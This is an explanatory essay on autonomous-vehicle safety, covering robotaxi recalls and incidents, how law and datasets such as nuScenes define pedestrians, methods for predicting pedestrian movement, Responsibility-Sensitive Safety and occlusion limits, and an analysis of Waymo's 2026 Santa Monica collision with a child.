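In May 2026 seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between such cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both, but doesn't specify which applied in these cases. The report does identify the failure in six events in Phoenix the month before, when cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them.

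In late June, Waymo finished updating the software in the 3,871 recalled vehicles so that they would recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars between October 1 and November 9. None caused a collision, but California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix, and the public description of the defect did not make clear whether the cars had failed to recognise the closures or had misjudged them.

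Flexible bollards present a similar problem, because they are made to bend. In *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, Potter describes a driverless Tesla that turned into a kerb extension closed off by plastic posts in Austin in August 2026. It stopped, crept forward, paused and then pushed through the posts with passengers aboard. The stop suggests that the car had detected them, though the video can't show whether the software or a remote employee chose to continue. Hitting the posts did little damage, but they marked a space that cars were supposed to stay out of, and a rule based only on the force of the impact would not account for that.

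Sometimes a car should hit a barrier. In November 2026 a Waymo car stopped on railway tracks in San Diego as the crossing gates came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car then reversed through a lowered gate, breaking the gate and its own rear window, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, which relayed a report by the local station CBS8. Waymo would not answer questions, so outsiders can't tell whether the car had detected the gate behind it. Rail-safety campaigns advise human drivers trapped on the tracks to drive through the gate, because a broken gate is much better than a collision with a train. To do this deliberately, a car would have to treat the gate as an obstacle and still compare the harm of hitting it with the harm of staying on the tracks.

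## Pedestrian: who counts as one

Software that allows for pedestrians stepping off the kerb, and gives them priority where traffic law requires it, needs a rule for who counts as a pedestrian. Lawmakers, dataset makers and safety engineers have reasons to define the term differently, and some people on the road are pedestrians under one definition but not another.

In California, where Waymo does much of its driving, section 467 of the Vehicle Code defines a pedestrian as a person who is afoot or using a human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle. The definition also covers riders of self-balancing devices such as the Segway, and people who need a motorised wheelchair because of a disability. Someone on a kick scooter is therefore a pedestrian, but someone on an electric scooter is not. These distinctions help settle who must yield and who is at fault after a crash. The code doesn't have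 to explain how to recognise a person, because human drivers already can.

Dataset makers write for annotators, who decide which shapes in a recording get a box. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) reproduces Waymo's instructions for its Open Dataset. Annotators label anyone they can recognise as a pedestrian and at least partly see, including people on skateboards, Segways and scooters. They label a person riding a bicycle as a "cyclist". They do not label people inside vehicles, mannequins, statues, posters or reflections, but they do label people standing on a car roof or the bed of a lorry. A pedestrian's box includes an umbrella or small child they are carrying, but not a shopping cart they are pushing. The instructions contain nothing about wheelchairs.

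*Mixed Signals*, a dataset of lidar recordings from several vehicles and a roadside unit, defines pedestrians more narrowly, as people travelling on foot. It puts electric scooters and hoverboards in a separate class, "portable personal mobility vehicles", and has no class for wheelchairs.

A functional definition would instead count any person outside a vehicle whom a collision could injure, however they are moving. The table applies all of these definitions and the *nuScenes* detection benchmark to eight cases. "Void" means that the benchmark does not score the object.

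| On or near the road | California law | Waymo's labels | nuScenes benchmark | *Mixed Signals* | Person a collision could injure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | Pedestrian | No specific rule | Void | No class | Yes |
| Someone pushing a bicycle | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Yes |
| Child on a kick scooter | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Void | Probably a mobility vehicle | Yes |
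| Road worker | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Yes |
| Officer directing traffic | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Yes |
| Person lying in the road | Unclear | Pedestrian, if recognisable | Pedestrian | Unclear | Yes |
| Mannequin | No | No label | No class of its own | No specific rule | No |
| Reflection of a person | No | No label | No class of its own | No label | No, but the real person may be nearby |

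Datasets disagree most about wheelchair users. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, labels a human "person" only if they would walk to move one metre and stop again. Under this test, which *CorrMem* (2026) reproduces, most wheelchair users are not labelled "person". *InfraParis* (2023) counts wheelchair users as "riders", together with people on horses and the drivers of road-cleaning cars. In *SearchAD* (2026), a dataset for finding rare objects, the wheelchair is a "rideable" object that gets a box whether or not anyone is sitting in it. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people with mobility aids, has nine categories of pedestrian, which distinguish someone alone in a wheelchair from someone pushing an empty one. These labels could lead to different driving. Prediction software that has learned that riders travel along the road at cycling speed may wrongly predict how a person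 crossing in a wheelchair will move.

The written definitions agree that someone pushing a bicycle, as the woman killed in Tempe was, is a pedestrian. But the software still has to tell walking from riding when the bicycle makes up much of the outline.

Someone who has collapsed in the road is not literally "afoot", though a court would be unlikely to excuse a driver on that ground. Annotators of nuScenes record posture separately from category, but they use one value for both sitting and lying down, so a person resting on a bench and a person unconscious in the lane can have identical labels.

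Neither a mannequin nor a reflection is a person, but they need different handling. A mannequin in the road is still an obstacle. A reflection in a shop window appears in the wrong place, but it may show someone who is about to come round the corner. Leaving reflections unlabelled helps stop a detector from placing a pedestrian inside the shop, but it also discards evidence that someone may be approaching.

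The functional definition is the best test of whom the car must detect, because it includes all six people in the table. It is too broad for deciding who goes first, since it also includes cyclists, who often have different rights and duties at the same crossing. A car could use the functional definition to decide whom to protect and the legal one to decide who has priority.

### What annotators do with the rules

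Even a detailed rule doesn't guarantee consistent labels. Vats and colleagues found that Waymo's labels often don't follow its own instructions, and sometimes change from one moment to the next in the same scene. They had to pick 101 images by hand to get a reliable test set.

They then gave several programs shorter and longer versions of the instructions and asked them to mark the pixels belonging to pedestrians. GroundedSAM, which is designed for short prompts, averaged 75% overlap with the correct outlines when given a single word, but only about 20% when given the full instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 68% and 69% on the same two prompts. The researchers' own system, which uses one component to draw the outlines and another to check them against the relevant rules, reached 81%. *CorrMem* describes a version that also stores past corrections and reached 84%. It still made mistakes,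 such as applying a stored rule about real bags to people and bags printed on a poster.

Some cases are ambiguous even to a careful annotator. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) reports that removing highly ambiguous examples from the training data improved a pedestrian detector's precision and its F1 score, which combines precision with recall. This is plausible, because a network can't learn a consistent rule from contradictory labels. But the car will still encounter ambiguous people on the street, so a developer who leaves them out of training needs another way to keep the car away from them, such as a rule against driving into occupied space.

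### How 23 classes became ten

The makers of nuScenes annotated people in more detail than they scored them. Seven of the dataset's 23 classes fall under the heading "human.pedestrian". *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that reproduces the published statistics, gives the number of boxes in each:

| Annotated class | Boxes | Class in the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
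| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | Void |
| Wheelchair | 503 | Void |
| Personal mobility | 395 | Void |

According to the supplement to *nuScenes*, the team merged similar classes, then removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten. Children, construction workers and police officers each had fewer than 10,000 too, but the team had already merged them with adults. Strollers had more annotations than police officers and still became void. The team therefore removed wheelchair users both because they had too few annotations and because it didn't judge them similar enough to other adults to merge the classes.

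The threshold doesn't explain every removal either. The class for things people push or pull, such as carts and bins, became void despite having 24,605 boxes.

A very small class may contain too few people to justify a separate score. Annotators labelled two frames a second in 20-second recordings, so one person who stays in view can account for about 40 boxes. The 503 wheelchair boxes could therefore come from as few as 13 people. The test set contains about 15% of the labelled frames, so it would have roughly 75 wheelchair boxes, possibly from only two people. A detector's score on two people would be a poor measure of how it handles wheelchair users in general.

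Merging wheelchair users into "pedestrian" would have avoided this problem and kept them in the scoring. The merged class would be less uniform, though, because a person and a wheelchair together have a different shape from someone standing. Under the actual scheme, a detector is not penalized for missing a wheelchair user, and if it correctly reports a person there, the detection would count as a false alarm because the benchmark has no box to match it.

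However, being in the merged class gives only limited protection. Children account for 2,066 of its 220,194 boxes, so a detector that missed every child could still have a recall of 99%. Separate results for each group would reveal such a failure. They matter because detectors do not find all groups of people equally well.

nuScenes has included wheelchair users since 2019, so *X World Accessibility Vision and Autonomy Meet* (2021) overstates the problem when it describes people with disabilities as "entirely absent" from large datasets. The ten benchmark classes have no wheelchair label, so a team that trains only on those classes won't have one. Researchers can still train on the bounding boxes for wheelchair users, and Fong and colleagues present the detailed classes as a way to study rare objects.

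None of this shows that a commercial robotaxi ignores wheelchair users. The nuScenes benchmark exists to compare research methods, and companies mostly don't publish the categories their cars use. Waymo's *Perception* page describes only the labels in its public dataset, and the cars may well distinguish more categories. One set of labels in the dataset has 28 categories, including birds and lane markers, but no separate category for children, wheelchair users or police officers.

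Scale AI, which annotated nuScenes, offers developers a standard "pedestrian" label that covers adults, children and babies, whether sitting or standing, according to its *Private Docs Introduction*. Customers can have the label split into adults and children, or discuss labels of their own. It is not public which of these options each robotaxi company has chosen.

### Mining text for missing pedestrians

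The nuScenes team knew about wheelchairs and chose not to score them, but a team can also overlook a group entirely. Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, looked for such gaps by collecting what people associate with the word "pedestrian". They argue that people recognise pedestrians by intuition, without an agreed specification, so a detector's training images become its definition of a pedestrian.

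The team used Google Books to find words that appear within a few words of "pedestrian", then added more from two online word-finding tools, for a total of 1,207 different words. They scored the words using word2vec, which turns each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They kept roughly the top quarter, or 303 words. The closest match to "pedestrian" was "walkway" in Wikipedia and "bicyclist" in Google News.

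Grouping these words by similarity didn't work. One group contained "elderly", "intoxicated", "cobblestone" and "arcade". The team instead reduced the list to 230 word stems, searched Twitter for each one together with "pedestrian", and collected about 1.3 million tweets. A topic model, which finds words that tend to occur in the same texts, produced 30 topics, which the researchers named by hand. Two were "disabled person needing help to cross" and "collapsing bridge". Software then extracted simple statements from the tweets, such as "bus hit wheelchair", to produce a network of 78 terms connected by 339 relations.

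The team chose to test "wheelchair" because it was closely linked to "pedestrian" but missing from four of the five datasets of people they had checked. They added 608 images of wheelchair users to training images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and retrained a detector called YOLOv5. They tried labelling the new images with one box around the person and the wheelchair together, and with a separate box for each. They then tested the detector on 106 wheelchair images it had not trained on, and on ordinary COCO photographs.

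| Test images | Boxes | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | Combined | 0.872 | 0.943 | 0.153 | 0.764 |
| Wheelchair users | Separate | 0.935 | 0.957 | 0.162 | 0.485 |
| COCO only | Combined | 0.745 | 0.747 | 0.324 | 0.329 |
| COCO only | Separate | 0.745 | 0.732 | 0.324 | 0.344 |

The row for wheelchair users with separate boxes corrects what appears to be a swap of two rows in the paper. The paper lists these figures under a test that mixed COCO photographs with the wheelchair images, while the figures it lists for the wheelchair images alone are almost the same as those for COCO.

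With combined boxes, the original detector missed about one wheelchair user in eight, and the retrained one missed about one in 18. The original detector already found most wheelchair users, probably because it had learned from COCO to find people in many postures. Retraining improved precision much more. The detector made more than five false reports for every correct one before retraining, and about one for every three correct ones afterwards.

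Part of that gain may come from the labels. If the annotators boxed only the wheelchair users, correctly detecting a bystander would count as a false alarm. The retrained detector would avoid this because it had a separate label, "Person-in-wheelchair". The paper does not break down the false alarms, so the size of this effect is unknown. Recall is the safer evidence of improvement, and it rose by seven percentage points on a small test.

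The experiment is good evidence for adding wheelchair images, but weaker evidence for mining text. Section 467 already names wheelchairs, as any disability organisation would, and the nuScenes team had a class for them before this work began. Barzamini and colleagues tested only one missing group, and did not compare their method with asking a few experts for a list.

Using word associations as a definition also has a more basic problem. "Walkway" is close to "pedestrian" because the two words appear in similar sentences, but a walkway isn't a kind of pedestrian. People had to decide that the category includes a person in a wheelchair but not a collapsing bridge. What people write about also differs from what happens on roads. A bridge collapse can produce thousands of tweets, while hardly anyone posts about a man who kneels by the kerb each morning to unload a van. The Google Books search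 covered 1500 to 2000, so it would have found little about electric scooters.

The researchers acknowledge they can't show the network is complete. As a partial check, they compared its terms with objects that other software had detected in six image datasets, and asked one independent researcher which matches were meaningful. Precision was about 0.7 on every dataset, and recall ranged from 0.52 to 0.63.

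Mined text is therefore more useful for suggesting who counts as a pedestrian than for defining the term. If developers start from everyone a collision could injure, a text search may help them notice people missing from their training images. The definition would still include any group the search missed.

### Which differences should change the driving

Once the car has recognised someone as a pedestrian, it may need to classify them further, and researchers have proposed many ways to do this. PedAnalyze's *Pedestrian Archetypes* lists 18 types, including the Distracted, the Drunk, the Kid and the Blind. *CAR* (2021), which adds details to the people in Cityscapes, records whether each person is a child, a police officer or a construction worker, whether they are lying down, and whether they are blind. It also marks people as hearing-impaired if they are wearing headphones. A distinction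 is worth making only if the car would drive differently because of it and its sensors can detect the difference in time.

Age passes the first test because the car may need to slow down for a child on the pavement when it could safely pass an adult. In 1.3 seconds, an adult walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.8 metres, while a child running at 3 metres per second covers 3.9 metres.

It need not be sure that the person is a child. In an invented example, slowing down costs two seconds. If the person is a child, it cuts the probability of a collision from 0.01 to 0.001, and if the person is an adult, it makes no difference. With the planner's earlier weights of 1 for a second of delay and 1,000 for a collision, slowing down is worthwhile when

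1,000 × (0.01 − 0.001) × p > 2

where p is the probability that the person is a child. That gives a threshold of about 22%. If the classifier passes on only its most likely label, "adult", the planner never learns that there was a 30% chance of a child and doesn't slow down. Passing on the probability would solve this, but the classifier needs training examples of children to estimate it well, and nuScenes has about one child's box for every hundred adults'.

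Blindness matters because drivers often rely on pedestrians to notice them. California law gives the right of way to a blind pedestrian who carries a white cane or uses a guide dog, and requires drivers to take reasonable precautions. But a car may not detect a thin cane until late, and many people with poor sight don't carry one. It would be safer if the car never relied on any pedestrian to notice it, and treated a cane or guide dog as a reason for extra caution. This would also protect people wearing headphones or looking at their phones.

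Extra caution isn't enough around a police officer directing traffic, because the car has to follow the officer's signals as well as avoid hitting them. If the officer waves the car through a red light, a car that treats them as an ordinary pedestrian may wait for them to cross. *CAR* records "police officer" as a detail about a pedestrian. This suits driving better than a separate class that replaces "pedestrian", because the person still has a pedestrian's protection if the software gets the role wrong.

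Conversely, if someone in a high-visibility vest waves to a friend, a car could mistake the wave for an instruction to go and drive into a junction against the lights. Besides clothing, the software would need to consider where the person is standing, whether other drivers are responding, and whether the gesture is meant for the car.

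## What a pedestrian may do next

After recognising someone as a pedestrian, an ADS still has to work out where they will be when the car reaches them. Physics is mostly enough to predict the path of a rolling barrel, but a person is going somewhere, may or may not have noticed the car, and may change course in response to what it does. Developers can have the software forecast what the person will probably do. They can also assume limits on what a person could reasonably do, and keep the car able to cope with anything within those limits.

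Both approaches have to allow for a lot of variation in how people cross roads. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) reviewed decades of research on this in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*. Pedestrians judge a vehicle's distance better than its speed, and children and older people are particularly poor at judging speed. Older people usually wait for longer gaps in the traffic, while people crossing in a group tend to pay less attention and accept shorter ones. Someone who is already walking crosses less cautiously than someone standing at the kerb. Rasouli and Tsotsos cite accepted gaps of 2 to 7 seconds for Germans and 2 to 8 seconds for Indians. At 30 mph, a 2-second gap is 27 metres and a 7-second gap is 94 metres, so detecting that a person wants to cross does not establish when they will step out.

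### From straight lines to negotiation

The simplest forecast assumes that a person will keep moving at their present speed and in their present direction. It needs no training data, and it works well for about half a second because people can't change speed or direction much in that time. But a person standing at the kerb has a velocity of zero, so the forecast keeps them there. Small measurement errors also grow over time. If the tracker misjudges someone's sideways speed by 0.3 metres per second, the forecast is off by 0.9 metres after three seconds, which can be enough to place them in the lane instead of on the pavement. And if the software loses track of the person, as Cruise's did in a 2023 crash in San Francisco, it has no velocity to project.

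A forecast can anticipate a turn if it includes where the person is going. The software seldom knows this, so it has to infer it. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, describe a method by Ziebart and colleagues that starts with possible destinations and a probability for each, taken from earlier recordings of people in the same place or from features such as doors. The method gives every route a cost, for example for passing close to an obstacle, and assumes that people usually choose cheap routes but not always the cheapest. As the person moves, the software updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

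P(goal, given the path so far) ∝ P(path so far, given the goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a girl is walking either to a bus stop further along the pavement, with a starting probability of 0.9, or to a school across the road, with a starting probability of 0.1. She slows down and drifts towards the kerb. Suppose the probability of this path is 0.05 if she is going to the bus stop and 0.6 if she is going to the school. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the path gives 0.045 for the bus stop and 0.06 for the school, so the school is now the more likely destination, at 57%. A constant-velocity forecast would still have her near the kerb, moving slowly. If the software instead starts from even odds because it is 8:30 on a school morning, the same drift raises the probability of the school to 92%.

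The method depends on listing the right goals, and no map will include the ball a child is chasing. The goals can also depend on the person's category, as they did in Uber's software, so a misclassified pedestrian may get the wrong goals or none. Some of these models assume that pedestrians behave rationally, which is a poor assumption for young children and people who are drunk.

Developers can instead train a neural network to find patterns in recorded movement. Camara and colleagues describe one network that forecasts pedestrians' paths at an intersection up to five seconds ahead. Another uses the scene to estimate where people might be heading and which routes attract them, then produces several possible paths. If a person is equally likely to pass a parked van on the left or the right, a network that can output only one path may average the two and forecast that the person will walk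 into the van.

In 2020 Camara and colleagues judged that machine learning worked well for detecting pedestrians but not yet for predicting what they would do, partly because prediction involves more variables and there was less labelled data for it. Since then, researchers have been able to train networks on far more recordings, including Waymo's motion dataset. But better benchmark scores wouldn't show that the forecasts are good enough for a planner, because forecasts can score well on the usual measures and still contain the errors that matter most.

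Researchers commonly measure a forecast's error as the distance between the forecast position and the real one, averaged over many people. Suppose 100 people are standing at kerbs, and within two seconds five of them walk 2.8 metres into the road. A model that forecasts nobody will move has an average error of only 14 centimetres, though it is wrong about the five people the car might hit. Some tests let a model offer several paths and count only the one closest to the real path. A model could then do well by always offering one path into the road and one along the pavement, whatever the person is doing.

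A forecast must give the planner accurate probabilities as well as accurate paths. If it puts the risk of a collision at 0.1% when the risk is really 1%, the car could carry on when it should slow down. Testers can check for such errors by collecting thousands of cases in which the model gave a 1% chance of a pedestrian stepping out, and checking whether the pedestrian did so in about one in 100 of them.

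Even a well-calibrated forecast can be wrong if it leaves out the car's effect on the pedestrian, who may step out because the car has slowed. Negotiation models are meant to account for this by choosing the car's action and predicting the pedestrian's response together.

Some of them use game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose a woman at the kerb would save five seconds by crossing now, but would wait up to 10,000 seconds if the car were otherwise certain to hit her. Crossing makes sense to her if the chance that the car won't stop is below 5 in 10,000, or one in 2,000. She can rarely be that sure a human driver will stop, so she waits for a gap. If she knows that a driverless car always stops, she has no reason to wait, and on a busy street the car might hardly move. Rasouli and Tsotsos warn that some people may even step in front of driverless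 cars to disrupt them.

Human drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first with a glance or a wave. Some evidence suggests that drivers are more likely to yield to a pedestrian who makes eye contact, which is impossible when the driver's seat is empty. Engineers have tried lights and projected signals as a substitute. In 2020, Camara and colleagues considered models of negotiation to be "still in their infancy". Data on these encounters had only recently become available, and the models cannot work without reliable detection and tracking.

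### Setting limits on what people may do

Even when a forecast is accurate, pedestrians will take a path with a 1% probability about once in 100 times. A second approach tries to guarantee that the car can cope with a whole range of behaviour, without estimating which behaviour is likely.

The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). It starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care. Drivers make reasonable assumptions about what others will do, because they could not drive at all if they had to prepare for the worst that everyone else could physically do. RSS turns these assumptions into numbers. Its five rules are to avoid hitting anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, to remember that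 other drivers may not give way when they should, to take care where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever possible without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind shows how the numbers work. The safe following distance is

d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car, and t the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

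Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 mph, t is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 16.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye prove that a car following this rule will never hit the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. Without a limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would have to allow for it stopping instantly, and the safe distance would rise to 27.7 metres. A higher limit covers more emergencies but slows traffic, so the researchers want regulators to set it.

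The same approach can apply to pedestrians. If the car assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, a person standing 3 metres from its lane needs at least 1.5 seconds to reach it. The car can continue safely if it will have passed by then or can still stop. It doesn't have to predict where the person is going or detect whether they have noticed it. But the guarantee doesn't cover somebody running at 3 metres per second, who would reach the lane in one second.

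RSS is meant to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that this distinction depends on what a particular society accepts. The standard IEEE 2846 (2022) covers the assumptions that an ADS makes about other road users. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) applies the standard to four traffic scenarios, using recordings of real traffic to find "reasonably foreseeable" limits on movement.

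Recordings are better than guesses because they can show how often people exceed a limit, but those people may have something in common. If developers set a maximum pedestrian speed to cover 99% of pedestrians in a dataset with as few children as nuScenes, it could be too low for every child who runs.

### People the car cannot detect yet

The hardest case for either approach is a person who was hidden before the car arrived, for example behind a parked van. The car has no earlier track of them, so it has to act on the possibility that someone is there.

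*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) quotes the RSS rule for a car that hits a pedestrian who has come out from behind something. Under this rule, the car is not responsible if it stopped accelerating as soon as the pedestrian came into view and its average speed from then until the collision was lower than the pedestrian's.

The condition on average speed is so strict that a car may have to pass parked vehicles at less than 10 km/h (6 mph) even when nobody is there. Yet in its documents, Mobileye rejects constant caution about hidden pedestrians as too defensive. It calculates that if the car had to allow for a sprinter, it would have to drive slower than 1 metre per second even when 5 metres from the parked cars. Graubohm and colleagues find the two positions hard to reconcile, and note that Mobileye doesn't disclose what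 it assumed when it wrote the rule. The rule also assigns responsibility without showing that the remaining risk to pedestrians is acceptable.

The team then built its own speed limit for passing parked vehicles. The car assumes that a person is standing in any hidden space large enough to hold one, and that they are about to cross. To stop before the point where that person could step into its path, a distance s ahead, the car must drive slower than

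v = √(t²a² + 2as) − t·a

where t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. The team chose moderate values: a reaction time of 1 second, braking at 6.5 metres per second squared, and a pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres per second. The car may then travel at 6.6 metres per second (15 mph) when it is 10 metres from that point, but at only 3.9 (9 mph) when it is 5 metres away. The limit no longer applies once the car is so close that a walker couldn't get in front of it.

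In a simulation, a car had to pass three parked camper vans with about 33 centimetres to spare, on a street with a 30 km/h limit. It took 16.8 seconds with no allowance for hidden people, and 29.1 seconds with moderate assumptions, which made it slow to less than walking pace at each van. With extreme assumptions, including icy roads and sprinting pedestrians, it took 76 seconds. The team deliberately chose a difficult case. The delay would have been much shorter if the car had passed farther from the parked vehicles, or if they had been low enough for roof-mounted sensors to see over.

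Even the moderate version doesn't protect everyone. Suppose a car moving at 5 metres per second is 2.5 metres, or half a second, from the point where someone could step out. A person with one metre to cover needs 0.63 seconds at 1.6 metres per second, so the formula lifts the speed limit. But Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can run at 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres per second. A child at that speed covers the metre in 0.36 seconds and is in front of the car before it arrives. Official tests have the same gap, since the European rules for approving automated vehicles use a pedestrian speed of 5 km/h in their collision tests, as does a widely used safety test with a child-sized dummy.

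The choice of limit therefore decides who is protected, and a child who runs is among the first to lose protection. By contrast, the principle of trust in German law lets drivers assume that other people will follow the rules, but only if those people are adults who show no clear sign of impaired judgement. A developer makes this choice for a whole fleet, whereas a human driver makes it for one car. For this reason, Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers alone should not decide which collisions a car may fail to avoid.

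That is a good reason to publish and debate the assumptions, although debate wouldn't remove the trade-off. Human drivers rarely crawl past every parked van either. If cities want both normal speeds and fewer such collisions, they may have to change the streets so that people can't step into the lane from hidden spaces right beside it.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, used video to reconstruct the events in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street at about 8:30 am. Five vehicles were queuing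 in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV stopped ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but still hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, says the SUV was double parked and that other children, a crossing guard and several other double-parked vehicles were nearby. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported that, according to police, the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard.

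Waymo presented the collision as evidence of its car's safety in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so at 6 mph it has (6/17)², or about 12%, of the energy it had at 17 mph, while at 14 mph it would still have 68%. If Waymo's figures are right, the car hit the girl with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with the modelled human driver. Energy is only a rough guide to the severity of the impact, since injuries also depend on which part of the car hits the child and how she falls.

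Waymo did not name the model or publish its calculation. The model was probably NIEON, which represents a human driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the model's response times come from data on human drivers who were watching the road, and that Waymo can adjust them to represent drivers who respond faster or slower. After responding, the modelled driver brakes progressively harder up to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). The 14 mph figure therefore depends on which response time Waymo chose, and probably on the assumption that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph.

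Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, objects to that assumption about speed. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a model of this kind measures how well a driver reacts once the child is visible, but not whether the driver should already have slowed down. A child appearing between stopped vehicles is an ordinary event at school drop-off time. Koopman told Axios, in *Robot vs. human* (2026), that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos or taken a different route, and that older drivers have better safety records than young ones despite their slower reflexes. In the same article, former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings called on Waymo to release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

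If the car had been going about 16 mph instead of 17, the same braking would have stopped it just as it reached the girl. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between the squares of the two speeds. Here the difference is 17² − 6² = 253, so a car starting at √253, or about 15.9 mph, would stop in the same distance. This assumes that the brakes took hold at the same place, that the contact speed was exactly 6 mph, and that the girl moved in the same way. If the car had already slowed to less than 6 mph when it hit her, the threshold would be slightly higher.

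Driving at 17 mph was legal there. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. By the same calculation, a car still driving at 15 mph would have stopped with about a tenth of the braking distance to spare. It might not have needed to stop. The girl came from the car's left and the contact was near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path and could have got clear if the car had arrived slightly later.

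A human driver could also have avoided the collision by approaching more slowly. Suppose the driver takes 0.8 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If they hit the girl at 14 mph after approaching at 17 mph, she must have come into view about 7.4 metres ahead. The same driver approaching at 13 mph could have stopped within that distance. Waymo may therefore be right that its car reacted better than a human would have from 17 mph, and Koopman may also be right that a careful driver would not have hit her. Investigators could help settle this by measuring how fast people drive down that street at drop-off time.

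The car would almost certainly have failed the RSS test for hidden pedestrians, though that test is Mobileye's, not Waymo's. If the car braked steadily from 17 to 6 mph, it averaged 11.5 mph, or 5.1 metres per second. For the car to pass, the girl would have had to run faster than that, on average, from the moment she emerged from between two vehicles.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to the speed limit. The NTSB is separately investigating the probable cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report from November 9, mentioned NHTSA's investigation but gave no outcome.

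NHTSA has also asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify school zones, children and groups of children. The answers would help show whether the car had any basis for treating that street differently from any other 25 mph road. Waymo replied, but the answers are blank in the public copy of its letter.

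## Destination: where the car is going and what outranks getting there

A self-driving car has to predict where a pedestrian is going, but its passenger tells it the destination. The software still has to work out what that destination means. Suppose a man who uses a walking frame orders a ride to a clinic for a 9:00 appointment. "Destination" could mean six different things on this trip.

| Meaning | On this trip | What can go wrong |
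|---|---|---|
| Map point | A pin in the middle of the clinic's building | The road nearest the pin may be a service alley |
| Route | A sequence of streets that ends outside the clinic | A street may close during the trip |
| Lane-level target | The right-hand lane for the last 100 metres | Traffic may keep the car in the left lane |
| Legal place to stop | A loading bay just past the entrance | The bay may be full, or reserved until 10:00 |
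| Place where a door can safely open | A clear stretch of kerb | A cyclist may be coming up beside the car |
| Passenger's purpose | Reaching the reception desk by 9:00 | The step-free entrance may be on the other side |

Routing software can work out the first three mostly from a stored map. A legal place to stop also depends on signs, the time of day and who is parked there. Whether a door can open safely may change within seconds. A cyclist 20 metres back, riding at 5 metres per second, will reach the door in four seconds. The passenger's purpose isn't on the map, and the address he typed gives only a hint of it.

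Research on driving models often keeps very little of this. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, for training and testing end-to-end driving models in rare situations. The dataset reduces the route to three commands: go straight, go left or go right. The researchers worked out each command from the route the recording car took over the next ten seconds. The commands apply at intersections and ramps, and don't specify speed, lane changes or steering around objects.

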